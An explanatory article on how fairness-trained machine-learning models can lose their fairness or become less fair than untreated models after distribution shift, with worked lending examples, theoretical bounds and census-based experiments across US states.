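# Fairness training under distribution shift: when it fails and when it makes treatment less fair

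## What fairness training does and how data change after it

Fairness training is a family of machine-learning techniques that make a model's decisions, or its mistakes, more equal across groups of people, such as men and women or Black and White applicants. Developers apply it to models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical follow-up. They fit the adjustment to a fixed set of records, the source data, and can check on similar records that the decisions or mistakes are about equal across groups. People then use the model somewhere else, or some years later, on new records, the target data. Any difference between the source and target data is a distribution shift, and after it the decisions or mistakes may no longer be equal. In some experiments, a model trained for fairness has ended up less fair than an untreated model, meaning the same kind of model trained for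 accuracy alone.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) used census survey records from 80,000 Californians to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The models had to give nearly equal rates of positive predictions for White and other residents, with a tolerance of 0.01, or about one percentage point. They were then run on eleven other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents are White. The average difference in those states was 0.079 for a model trained under the requirement, 0.040 for a model whose outputs were adjusted after training, and 0.122 for a California model with no fairness correction. Fairness training lost a good part of its effect outside California but still left a smaller difference than no correction. A lender who fits a credit model in one state and uses it in another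 is in the same position.

### Measuring the gap

A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a chosen rate, and the common fairness criteria differ in which rate they compare. For a lender with two groups of applicants, a and b, let A be an applicant's group, with Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Ŷ = 1 if the lender grants the loan.

Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in both groups:

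P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed, compares only the people who would repay. It requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds, from the same paper, is stricter. It also requires equal false positive rates, so the people who would default must have the same chance of a loan in both groups:

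P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Suppose each group has 100 applicants and the lender's model decides as follows.

| | Group a | Group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 | |
| Accepted among those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 28 (70%) | 0.10 |
| Accepted among those who would default | 8 of 40 (20%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 0.10 |
| Accepted overall | 56 (56%) | 34 (34%) | 0.22 |

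The demographic parity gap is 0.22 and the equal opportunity gap is 0.10. Equalized odds involves two differences, which researchers combine in different ways. *Context matters for fairness* (Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi, 2022) adds them, which would give 0.20 here. Some studies report the ratio of acceptance rates instead of the difference. In the example it is 34/56, or 0.61, well under the 0.8 that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact.

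The criteria can pull against each other. A perfect model would lend to exactly the 60 and the 40 who repay. It satisfies equalized odds, yet it has a demographic parity gap of 0.20. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, and they add that a lender could satisfy it by picking carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. (Whether any of these gaps measures unfairness is a dispute of its own.)

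### Where a fairness method acts

A developer can intervene for fairness before training, during training, or on the model's outputs afterwards. Each kind of intervention fits something to the source data, and that fit can be wrong once the data shift.

In reweighting, the developer gives each record a weight before training. The weight is the share of all people with that record's outcome, divided by the share of the record's group with that outcome. In the example, half of all 200 applicants repay, but the rate is 60% in group a and 40% in group b. A repaying applicant therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 in group a and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 in group b. After weighting, both groups repay at the same rate, so group membership on its own no longer predicts repayment. The developer needs only four counts from the source data to compute the weights.

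Another method of this kind, learned fair representations, changes the records themselves. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a new representation of the data that achieves demographic parity while keeping as much of the original information as possible. The method fits a map from the old records to new ones, and kinds of people who are rare in the source data have little influence on that map.

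During training, the developer changes the objective. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, give the general form for a model f:

minimize E[loss(f(X), Y)] subject to E[g(f(X), A)] ≤ ε

Here X stands for the inputs, g measures how far the outputs depend on the group, and ε is the tolerance. Both averages are over the source data. A penalty replaces the hard limit by adding g, times a multiplier, to the loss. An adversary is a second model that the developer trains to guess the group from the first model's output. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes penalizing the first model each time the guess is correct. All of these methods fit the model's own parameters so that its outputs depend little on the group, on average, across the source records. The formula does not limit that dependence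 for a different mix of people.

Finally, a developer can adjust a trained model's outputs without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues start from a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and set cut-offs separately for each group. Equal opportunity needs only one cut-off per group, but equalized odds may need two, with people whose scores fall between them decided at random. The developer chooses the cut-offs using the joint distribution of score, group and true outcome, estimated from the source data. If the model is then used in another state where one group's scores are lower, the old cut-off approves a smaller share of that group.

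Even before any shift, these methods differ widely in how much they narrow gaps between groups, so a model trained for fairness may still be unfair. In US-wide census data, Ding and colleagues found a gap of 17.7 percentage points between White and Black people's rates of positive predictions. Learned fair representations reduced the gap to 16.6 points and group-specific cut-offs reduced it to 0.3, with a similar loss of accuracy.

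It is less clear which family holds up best under a shift. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares all three by training on synthetic records and testing on real ones, which is a kind of shift. The synthetic records were generated under differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that nobody can infer much about any one person. Adjusting the outputs proved more reliable than intervening earlier. In the Californian experiment, adjusting the outputs also did better than training under a constraint for demographic parity (0.040 against 0.079). For equal opportunity, Taturyan and colleagues found the opposite order, with 0.036 for the model trained under a constraint, 0.057 for the one with adjusted outputs, and 0.081 for the untreated model. The results for adjusted outputs varied a lot between runs, so even this reversal is uncertain, and a general ranking looks premature.

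### How data change

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the probability of each outcome for people with the same inputs stays the same. A bank that moves from a city of salaried workers into a farming county gets applicants with different jobs and incomes, but an applicant with a given file is as likely to repay as before.

Label shift is a change in how frequent the outcomes are, P(Y), while people with a given outcome look the same as before. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where the frequency changes by a different amount in each group. Their example is a hospital model from 2019 that is still in use in 2023, after a disease has become much more common in one group and no more common in the other. The effect on the gap follows from one line of arithmetic. If a share π of a group has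 the positive outcome, then

acceptance rate = π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate)

Suppose half of group a repays its loans, and a lending model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for that group. Its acceptance rate is then 0.50. In group b, 40% repay and the rates are 0.8 and 0.3, which also gives an acceptance rate of 0.50, so demographic parity holds. Then a recession hits group b and only 20% repay. The model and its error rates stay the same, but group b's acceptance rate falls to 0.40, which opens a gap of 0.10 between the groups. Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalized odds, once achieved, carries over exactly under this kind of shift, because the error rates do not change.

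Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X). For example, applicants with the same credit file may become more or less likely to repay. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), employment variables gained predictive weight during a simulated recession. The demographic parity gap between races ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03 over the test years, with the largest swings around the recession.

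The relationship between group and outcome can also reverse. Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, split an older census dataset by country of birth. Among the US-born, 26.9% of White people and 13.9% of others earned more than $50,000. Among the foreign-born, the figures were 17.4% and 23%. Reweighting fitted to the US-born gives high earners who are not White a weight of about 1.8, but the same formula applied to the foreign-born gives high earners who are not White about 0.84. The weights fitted to the US-born therefore correct in the wrong direction for the foreign-born.

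One group can also become a larger share of the population. If nothing else changes, this doesn't change the gap between the groups' positive rates under a fixed model. Taturyan and colleagues give the example of a model with positive rates of 80% in one group and 40% in the other. As the second group's share grows from 0% to 100%, the overall positive rate falls from 80% to 40%, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 percentage points. The gap changes only if the people within the groups change as well. They usually do, particularly when a category is a catch-all. For example, Ghodsi and colleagues merge seven of nine census race codes into "Other", which covers rather different people in Hawaii and in Alabama.

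Real shifts mix these types. In the 2019 data that Ghodsi and colleagues tabulate, California is 4% Black and about 44% of its workers earn more than $50,000, while Mississippi is 30% Black and about 28% do. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) treats a move between states as covariate shift and a move from 2014 to 2018 as label shift. Both are best read as modelling choices. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) found that the shifts in two medical applications were more complicated than the literature often assumes. This matters because whether a remedy works depends heavily on the structure of the shift.

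### Partial loss, full loss and reversal

Sometimes the full benefit of fairness training remains after a shift. When it does not, the treated model's gap on the target data may be smaller than the untreated model's (partial loss), about the same (full loss), or larger (reversal).

All three occur in one experiment on chest X-rays. In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect an enlarged heart, then skewed the data so that training patients were younger and test patients older. They measured the gap as the percentage by which true and false positive rates change with each decade of age.

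| Training | Gap, no shift | Gap, strongest shift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 32.2 | 32.3 | |
| Extra weight on cases an initial model got wrong | 24.2 | 30.3 | Partial loss |
| Adversary that predicts age | 21.7 | 32.2 | Full loss |
| Ages evened out in every training batch | 30.9 | 38.0 | Reversal |
| Extra weight on the worst-off age group | 21.3 | 35.9 | Reversal |

The method in the last row is a form of worst-case training, which developers also use against distribution shift itself. The standard errors are around 0.3, so the reversals are not noise, but the methods do not always produce them. On a second X-ray collection, where the finding was fluid around the lungs, the untreated model's gap under the strongest shift was 18.2, and all four treated models had smaller gaps.

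The gap grew by 10.5 points with the adversary and by only 7.1 with evened-out ages, yet the evened-out ages produced the reversal. Growth from source to target is the wrong comparison because it leaves out the untreated model. If a treated model's gap rises from 0.02 to 0.10 while the untreated model's rises from 0.12 to 0.20, the treatment has kept its whole advantage. If the treated model's gap stays at 0.05 while the untreated model's shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03, that is a reversal, even though the treated model's gap did not grow. Detecting a reversal requires testing an untreated model on the same target data with the same measure.

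This limits what a lender can learn from monitoring. Narla describes a credit model that passes its fairness audit at launch. Six months later, the regional mix of applicants has changed and the fairness gap exceeds the level that would have blocked the model's release, but accuracy is steady and no alarm goes off. A monitor on the gap would detect the problem, but the lender still wouldn't know whether to remove the fairness adjustment, because the unadjusted model might be doing worse.

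Fairness methods can backfire even without a shift, so attributing a reversal to the shift also requires comparing the treated and untreated models on source data. Narla applied group-specific cut-offs in eight evaluations from lending, criminal justice, education and other fields. Where the untreated model's demographic parity gap was already below 0.05, the cut-offs widened it in three of four cases, though this is a small sample. Singh and colleagues made the comparison on both source and target data. They held back eleven north-eastern states from a set of 2018 US mortgage applications, trained models with and without reweighting on the rest, and tested both versions on applications from the training states and from the north-east.

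## Theory: how a fair rule can become less fair than an untreated one

One score and two cut-offs are enough to produce a reversal, even in an ordinary population. The two examples that follow use invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and don't describe a real lender or dataset.

### A correction larger than the gap

A lender scores every applicant between 0 and 1 and accepts anyone who scores at least 0.5. In the source data, group A's scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and group B's run evenly from 0 to 0.8. The lender therefore accepts 50% of group A, but only the 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of group B who score between 0.5 and 0.8. To close this gap of 12.5 percentage points, the lender lowers group B's cut-off to 0.4. Half of group B now gets a loan, the same share as in group A.

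Then group B changes. On the target data its scores run evenly from 0 to a new maximum u, while group A's scores stay as they were. A cut-off of c lets through a share 1 − c/u of group B, provided u is at least c. Group A's rate is still 50%, so the gaps are:

treated gap = |0.5 − 0.4/u|

untreated gap = |0.5 − 0.5/u|

| Group B's top score, u | B accepted, treated | B accepted, untreated | Treated gap (points) | Untreated gap (points) | Outcome |
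|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7 | 33.3 | Partial loss |
| 0.8 (source) | 50% | 37.5% | 0 | 12.5 | |
| 0.9 | 55.6% | 44.4% | 5.6 | 5.6 | Full loss (break-even) |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 0 | Reversal |

The lower cut-off adds 0.1/u to group B's acceptance rate. That is 12.5 points in the source data and still 10 points at u = 1, but by then there is no gap left to correct. In general, a correction of c points applied to a gap of d points leaves |d − c|, which is larger than d once c is more than twice d. At u = 0.9 the correction is 11.1 points and the untreated gap is 5.6, so the two rules tie. (The tie falls halfway between 0.8 and 1 whatever common cut-off the lender starts from, as long as that cut-off is no higher than 0.8.)

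The treated rule becomes less fair than the untreated one when group B catches up, because the lender keeps compensating for a difference that no longer exists. Group A is now at a disadvantage. The lender refuses an applicant from group A who scores 0.45 and accepts one from group B with the same score. Some people would defend that as a remedy for past disadvantage, but by demographic parity, the lender's own criterion, it is less fair than doing nothing. If group B falls further behind instead, the treatment still narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A lender who expects u to change could choose a cut-off that limits the largest gap over the whole range, rather than one that closes the gap only when u is 0.8.

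### A correction built on an unstable feature

The treatment can also harm the group it was meant to protect. In this constructed example, a model decides using one of two yes-or-no features. The first is whether the applicant has held a job for two years, which is true of 55% of group A and 45% of group B in every city. The second is whether the applicant has a certificate from a money-management course, which is true of half of each group in the source city.

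Suppose job history predicts repayment wrongly for 30% of the source applicants and the certificate for 32%. An untreated model uses job history and has a demographic parity gap of 10 points. The developer then adds a fairness penalty, so that training minimizes the error rate plus λ times the gap. This sum is 0.30 + 0.10λ for job history and 0.32 for the certificate, which has no gap. For any λ above 0.2, the trained model therefore uses the certificate. On the source data, the gap falls to zero while the error rate rises by only two points.

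In the next city the course ran mostly in neighbourhoods where few members of group B live. Half of group A still has the certificate, but only 20% of group B does. The treated model's gap is 30 points and the untreated model's is still 10. The treated model accepts 20% of group B, compared with the 45% that the untreated model would have accepted.

No test on the source city's records would have exposed the problem, because the certificate is the more balanced feature in those records. A real model has many more features, and a penalty usually shifts weight among them gradually instead of replacing one with another, but the risk is the same.

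A single counterexample refutes the idea that fairness training can at worst do nothing, but it doesn't show how often the training does harm. In the cut-off example, if u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.6 and 1, the treated rule is less fair than the untreated one a quarter of the time. If u stays between 0.7 and 0.85, this never happens. The frequency in practice depends on which shifts real populations go through, so estimating it requires data on those shifts.

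### Splitting the target gap

A simple identity helps to explain what went wrong in each case. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, use it to study chest X-ray models that move between hospitals. Take any rate that is an average over individuals, such as the acceptance rate or the true positive rate. Then, for groups A and B,

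target gap = source gap + (change in A's rate) − (change in B's rate)

where each gap is A's rate minus B's, and each change is the target rate minus the source rate. The signs matter. Studies often report gaps as absolute values, and those don't add up in this way.

| Constructed example | Source gap | Change in A | Change in B | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs (u = 1), untreated | 12.5 | 0 | +12.5 | 0 |
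| Cut-offs (u = 1), treated | 0 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Certificate, untreated | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Certificate, treated | 0 | 0 | −30 | 30 |

Fairness training targets the source gap but doesn't constrain the two changes. With the cut-offs, the shift affects both rules about equally, and the untreated rule ends up fairer because it started with a gap in the opposite direction, which the shift cancels. With the certificate, the shift doesn't affect the untreated model but strongly affects the treated one. A developer could fix the cut-offs by re-estimating group B's scores, but the certificate model needs a different feature.

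The identity holds for any model and any shift, but it doesn't explain why a group's rate changed. It implies that a model can get worse for everyone and stay equally fair, as long as both groups lose the same amount. Yang and colleagues conclude that it matters both to close the source gap and to keep the effect of the shift similar across groups.

### How far a gap can grow

The identity gives a guarantee if there is a limit on how much each group's rate can change. Chen, Raab and colleagues work out such limits in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. They take a fixed rule, set a budget for how far each group's data may move, and look for the largest gap that any target data within the budgets could produce. This avoids predicting how the population will change, but someone still has to choose the budgets, and the usefulness of the guarantee depends on that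 choice.

Their covariate-shift result for demographic parity uses two quantities per group. β is the group's acceptance rate on the source data. ω(x) is a ratio: how common people with inputs x are in the group's target data, divided by how common they are in its source data. If nothing shifts, ω equals 1 everywhere and its variance is zero. The bound is

target gap ≤ source gap + the sum over both groups of √(β(1 − β) × Var(ω))

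The proof starts from the same split as the identity. The change in a group's acceptance rate equals the covariance, on the source data, between ω and the probability of acceptance, so the rate rises if the people who become more common are those the rule accepts. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the variance of an acceptance probability with average β can't exceed β(1 − β). Since β(1 − β) is largest at β = 0.5, the bound lets the gap grow most when the rule accepts about half of a group.

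In the cut-off example with u = 0.6, ω is 4/3 for group B's scores up to 0.6 and zero above that, so its variance is 1/3. The treated rule accepts half of group B in the source, so its gap can be at most √(0.25 × 1/3), or 28.9 points. Its actual gap is 16.7 points. For the untreated rule, the bound is 40.5 points and the actual gap is 33.3 points.

The theorem gives no bound for u above 0.8, because some people in group B then have scores that never occurred in the group's source data, and computing ω means dividing by zero. It therefore does not cover the break-even at 0.9 or the reversal at 1. This is a serious restriction in practice, since a common worry when a model is used in a new setting is that some people there will be unlike anyone in the training data.

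Even where the bound applies, a developer can't use it to tell which of two models will be fairer. In the certificate example, the variance of ω for group B is 0.36, and the treated model's bound is √(0.25 × 0.36) = 30 points, which equals its actual gap. If the two features are independent within group B, the untreated model's bound is 39.8 points, although its actual gap is 10. A developer who chose the model with the lower bound would therefore choose the less fair one. The bound depends on how much the population shifted and how many people the model accepted, but not on whether the model uses the feature that shifted.

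For label shift the bound is simpler. With two groups,

target gap ≤ source gap + the sum over both groups of (change in the share with a positive outcome) × |true positive rate − false positive rate|

In the earlier recession example, group B's repayment rate fell by 20 points and its true and false positive rates differed by 0.5. The gap could therefore grow by at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 points, and it grew by the full 10. If group A's repayment rate also falls, by 10 points, and its true and false positive rates differ by 0.6, the bound rises to 16 points because it adds the sizes of the changes and ignores their directions. The actual gap, however, shrinks to 4 points because both groups' acceptance rates fall.

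The last factor in that formula measures how well the rule separates people who repay from people who don't. Label shift doesn't widen the gap if the rule is no better than chance. The more accurate the rule is, the more the gap can grow. Asiaee and Aryan prove that, unless the rule is no better than chance, demographic parity can hold both before and after a label shift only if the groups' outcome rates change in one exact proportion. In the recession example, group B's repayment rate falls by 20 points, so group A's would have to fall by 16.7 points to preserve parity. Exact parity is therefore lost after almost any such shift, but that doesn't make the treated rule worse than an untreated one, which was not at parity to begin with.

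Equal opportunity, by contrast, is unaffected by label shift but can fail under covariate shift, because the true positive rate depends on which qualified people apply. If the scores of qualified applicants in one group move closer to the cut-off, the rule will reject more of them. For this case, Chen and colleagues find the highest and lowest true positive rates that each group could reach within its budget, then take the worst combination.

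The bounds are close to the true change in some cases and well above it in others. One of the paper's tests simulates a covariate shift in which applicants just below a cut-off improve their files. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cut-off is 0.5, and only people in one group who are within 0.1 of it try to improve. Those closer to the cut-off are more likely to succeed, and half of them do overall. That group's acceptance rate rises by 5 points, while the theorem allows 12.9. (The paper's simplified formula for this case leaves out the square root and would give 1.7 points, which is less than the true rise.) If both groups respond in the same way, the gap between them doesn't change, but the bound is 25.8 points. Another test simulates a label shift, where people become qualified or not according to how well each choice has worked out. There the bound is close to the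 outcome when the groups' acceptance rates move in opposite directions, but too high when they move together.

Chen and colleagues also tested the bounds on about 1.6 million US census survey records, with women and men as the groups and an income above $50,000 as the outcome. When rules from 2014 were applied to 2018 data from the same state, the label-shift bound was above the real change in the gap and of the same order of magnitude. When rules from one state were applied to another, the covariate-shift bound on demographic parity was useful only for some choices of cut-off. The data did not exactly fit the assumed type of shift in either case. A developer also cannot handle a mixture of the two shifts by adding the bounds, because that would require information about the distributions in between.

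A bound of this kind describes the worst case. A small bound is reassuring if the budgets are right, but a large one is only weak evidence of danger because the real shift may be far from the worst case.

### Parity at the majority's rate

Both constructed examples depend on people within group B changing. The relative sizes of the groups are a separate concern. *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* (Lei, Gohari and Farnia, 2024) shows that training for demographic parity on groups of unequal size pulls everyone's outcomes towards the majority's. This analysis is the basis for a training method called sensitive attribute-based distributionally robust optimization (SA-DRO).

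The argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that 80% of applicants belong to a majority in which 60% repay, and 20% belong to a minority in which 30% repay. Assume also that the model could predict every repayment correctly if nobody constrained it. Demographic parity requires one acceptance rate r for both groups. In a group where a share p repays, the model must then get at least |r − p| of the decisions wrong. The lowest possible error rate overall is

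0.8 × |r − 0.6| + 0.2 × |r − 0.3|

The error is 6% at r = 0.6, 15% at r = 0.45, halfway between the groups, and 24% at the minority's own rate of 0.3. Each percentage point that r drops below 0.6 adds 0.8 points of error in the majority and removes 0.2 in the minority, so the best choice is the majority's rate. The same reasoning applies to any majority, even one of 51%, so under exact parity the most accurate rule gives every group the majority's rate.

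Lei and colleagues prove a version that allows some violation of parity. Let the majority's share be 1/2 + δ, and let ε be the permitted violation, measured by adding up how far each group's prediction rates are from the overall rates. Then the distance between any group's predictions and the majority's true outcomes is at most (1/2 + 1/(4δ)) × ε. For yes-or-no decisions, this distance is the difference in positive rates. With a majority of 80% and ε = 0.05, it is at most 6.7 percentage points. With a majority of 51% and the same ε, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it is no longer useful.

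The theorem assumes that the inputs and the group fully determine the outcome, and that training can produce any rule, including a randomized one. Lei and colleagues can relax the first assumption only under further conditions, which they could not check on their own datasets. For some other common fairness penalties, they prove a weaker result that limits the average distance over the population rather than the distance for every group. The analysis does not apply to equalized odds.

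Their experiments show the predicted drift. They used COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants where the outcome is whether the person reoffended, and Adult, an older census dataset where the outcome is whether income exceeded $50,000. They sampled both so that one group made up 80% of the records. The table gives the share of negative predictions in each group for a neural network with and without a demographic parity penalty.

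| Data and training | Majority | Minority | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, untreated | 46.0% | 74.7% | 68.0% |
| COMPAS, parity penalty | 46.3% | 49.0% | 66.8% |
| COMPAS, parity penalty with SA-DRO | 61.6% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Adult, untreated | 74.0% | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| Adult, parity penalty | 75.0% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Adult, parity penalty with SA-DRO | 83.4% | 84.6% | 82.5% |

With the penalty alone, the majority's rate barely changes, and nearly all the adjustment is in the minority's rate. In another test, Lei and colleagues used a model to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female, with hair colour as the protected attribute and 80% of the people blond. The untreated model labelled 57.3% of the non-blond people as female. The model trained for parity labelled 98.8% of them as female, with almost the same overall accuracy. This model was close to parity but not fairer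 in any useful sense.

SA-DRO trains the model for the worst-case group proportions within a set distance of the observed ones. It alternates between improving the model and shifting weight towards the group that currently makes the objective worst, so the majority no longer has a fixed advantage. In both datasets, the two groups' common rate therefore ends up about midway between their untreated rates.

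A change in group shares alone leaves the demographic parity gap unchanged, as Taturyan and colleagues point out, so the gap does not reverse here. Accuracy suffers instead. Lei and colleagues split Adult records among four participants who trained a model jointly. One participant's records were 80% female and the others' were 20% female. For the participant with the unusual mix, the parity penalty cut the gap from 0.208 to 0.022, but accuracy fell from 82.5% to 74.8%. A fair model trained only on that participant's own records could have reached 79.0%. With SA-DRO, accuracy was 79.3% and the gap was 0.041. A lender who trains where group A is the majority and then moves to a place where group B is the majority should expect a similar result, with equal approval rates set at the wrong level for most of the new applicants.

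Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, give an exact condition for when enforcing fairness lowers overall accuracy in the target population. They study training that equalizes error rates between two groups, and assume that each group's error rate is the same in the source and the target. Suppose an untreated model misclassifies 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and a fair model misclassifies 22% of each. The fair model makes fewer errors overall only if the majority's share of the target population is below (30 − 22)/(30 − 10), or 40%. Enforcing fairness therefore improves overall accuracy when the source data heavily under-represent the minority, and can reduce it when the under-representation is mild. Under the same assumption, the fair model's error rates remain equal across groups in the target even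 if its overall accuracy is lower.

### When equality carries over

Other results identify shifts under which a fair model stays fair. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022), An, Che and colleagues consider a population divided by some further factor, such as type of job, whose distribution changes between source and target. They prove that equalized odds carries over if the model's error rates are equal across groups within every value of that factor, not just on average.

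The difference matters because averages can hide errors that cancel out. In another constructed case, a lender's true positive rate for group A is 70% among salaried people and 90% among the self-employed, and for group B the rates are reversed. If half of each group's creditworthy applicants are self-employed, both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and equal opportunity holds. If that share rises to 80% in both groups, the rates become 86% for group A and 74% for group B. This creates a gap of 12 points, even though the model and its true positive rate for each type of applicant are unchanged and the mix of applicants shifted in the same way in both groups.

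Requiring equality separately among salaried and self-employed people would have avoided this. In An and colleagues' experiments, a fair source model remained fair under one shift of this kind. But to impose such a requirement, the developer has to know which factor will change, have it on record, and have enough people from each group at every value of that factor to estimate the error rates.

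## Census records across states and years

The US Census Bureau asks people in every state the same questions each year, so its records can help show how often real populations change enough to undo a fairness correction. For a long time, fairness researchers used very little of this data, and most relied on the Adult dataset, which covers 48,842 people from a 1994 survey. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used Adult.

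They also rebuilt Adult from the original survey and found that its income threshold of $50,000 is unusual. In 1994, it lay at the 76th percentile of individual income overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A simple model was correct for 85% of all people but 92.7% of women, because almost all the women were below the threshold. Fairness methods reduced accuracy considerably more with a threshold near $25,000, so findings on Adult partly reflect the choice of threshold.

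Ding and colleagues built the replacement, Folktables, from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. Folktables defines five prediction tasks.

| What the model predicts | People included | Records in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Over 16, with some work and income | 1,664,500 |
| Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 |
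| Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 |
| Employment | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | Employed, over 16 | 1,466,648 |

Each task has 255 datasets, one for each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. A researcher can train on any one and test on any other.

### From one state to another

Ding and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. They trained an untreated model on each state's income records, then applied three treatments for demographic parity between races: learned fair representations, group-specific cut-offs and the reductions method. The reductions method turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems that give errors different weights, then combines the resulting models into one randomized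 rule.

The treatments' effects varied by state even when the training and test records came from the same state. Learned fair representations cut the gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Group-specific cut-offs reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. A more recent paper, *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026), found less variation. The same fairness constraint, fitted separately in each state, left 34.4% of an income disparity in place in California and 35.7% in Texas. But that comparison covered only two large states and tested each model only in the state where it was trained.

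Ding and colleagues tested models from several states, with and without group-specific cut-offs, each on the 49 other states. Accuracy and the parity gap varied widely for both versions and could rise or fall. A model that had reached parity in its own state often lost it elsewhere. Results were similarly unpredictable for equal opportunity and for the other four tasks.

This unpredictability is a greater risk for a treated model than for an untreated one, because a model that starts at parity can only stay there or move away from it, while an untreated model's gap may well shrink. But the experiment does not establish that any treated model ended up less fair than an untreated one, because it plots their results separately and gives no paired figures for the same target state.

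A developer with records from every state can avoid the problem by fitting a separate model and treatment for each state. Ding and colleagues compared this approach with a single national model. The gap in the table is the rate of positive predictions for White people minus the rate for Black people, in percentage points.

| Treatment | Accuracy, national | Gap, national | Accuracy, state by state | Gap, state by state |
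|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| Learned fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Group-specific cut-offs | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Fitting each state separately raised accuracy by about one point and, with learned fair representations, narrowed the gap. The −0.6 means Black people had a slightly higher rate nationwide, although the cut-offs aimed at parity within each state. This can happen because the groups are spread unevenly across richer and poorer states. A lender that wants parity therefore has to choose between parity within each state and parity nationwide.

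### Counting reversals

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) reports the comparison that Ding and colleagues left out, using the Folktables task on public health insurance. Each of the 100 runs trained models on 20,000 Californian records and tested them on 5,000 new records from California and from each of seven other states. The untreated model was a linear support vector machine, which decides by a weighted sum of the inputs. The treated model was also a linear support vector machine, but it was trained with the reductions method for equal opportunity across five racial groups.

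The fairness measure is the lowest group true positive rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equality. The results also include the number of runs in which a statistical test rejected equal true positive rates. If the rates were truly equal, the test would reject equality by chance in about 5 runs out of 100.

| Test state | Ratio, untreated | Ratio, treated | Failed runs, untreated | Failed runs, treated | Outcome |
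|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (source) | 0.737 | 0.776 | 21 | 6 | |
| Arizona | 0.729 | 0.751 | 14 | 10 | Partial loss |
| Illinois | 0.752 | 0.746 | 22 | 10 | Mixed |
| Florida | 0.701 | 0.701 | 10 | 12 | Full loss |
| Georgia | 0.765 | 0.746 | 7 | 22 | Reversal |
| New York | 0.789 | 0.766 | 3 | 13 | Reversal |
| Texas | 0.748 | 0.720 | 5 | 13 | Reversal |
| Massachusetts | 0.758 | 0.688 | 6 | 35 | Reversal |

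Fairness training improved fairness in California but reduced it in four of the seven other states. The clearest case is Massachusetts, where the ratio fell by 0.07. The ratio varied by about 0.1 from run to run, so an average over 100 runs is uncertain by about 0.01. The drops in Georgia, New York and Texas were only 0.02 to 0.03, which would be weak evidence alone. But in all three states more tests failed, and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all five groups instead of just the highest and lowest, also rose.

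A milder treatment, which limits the covariance between a person's group and the model's score, had smaller benefits and harms. It raised the ratio in California by only 0.02, and its ratio was clearly lower than the untreated model's only in Massachusetts. This fits the earlier cut-off example, where a larger correction is more likely to overshoot, but two methods are too few to establish a rule.

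The same experiment by sex showed little benefit or harm. In every state, the untreated ratio was already between 0.93 and 0.96, and none of the three fairness methods tested changed it by more than 0.002. The number of reversals therefore depends on how much unfairness there was to correct.

A model trained on California alone can still avoid a reversal. The paper's own method, CNACR, penalizes differences in loss between groups among people with the same outcome, and differences in loss between the two outcomes. By race, it had a higher ratio than the untreated model in all eight states. But its F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the positive cases without false alarms, was lower in Texas, Florida and Georgia.

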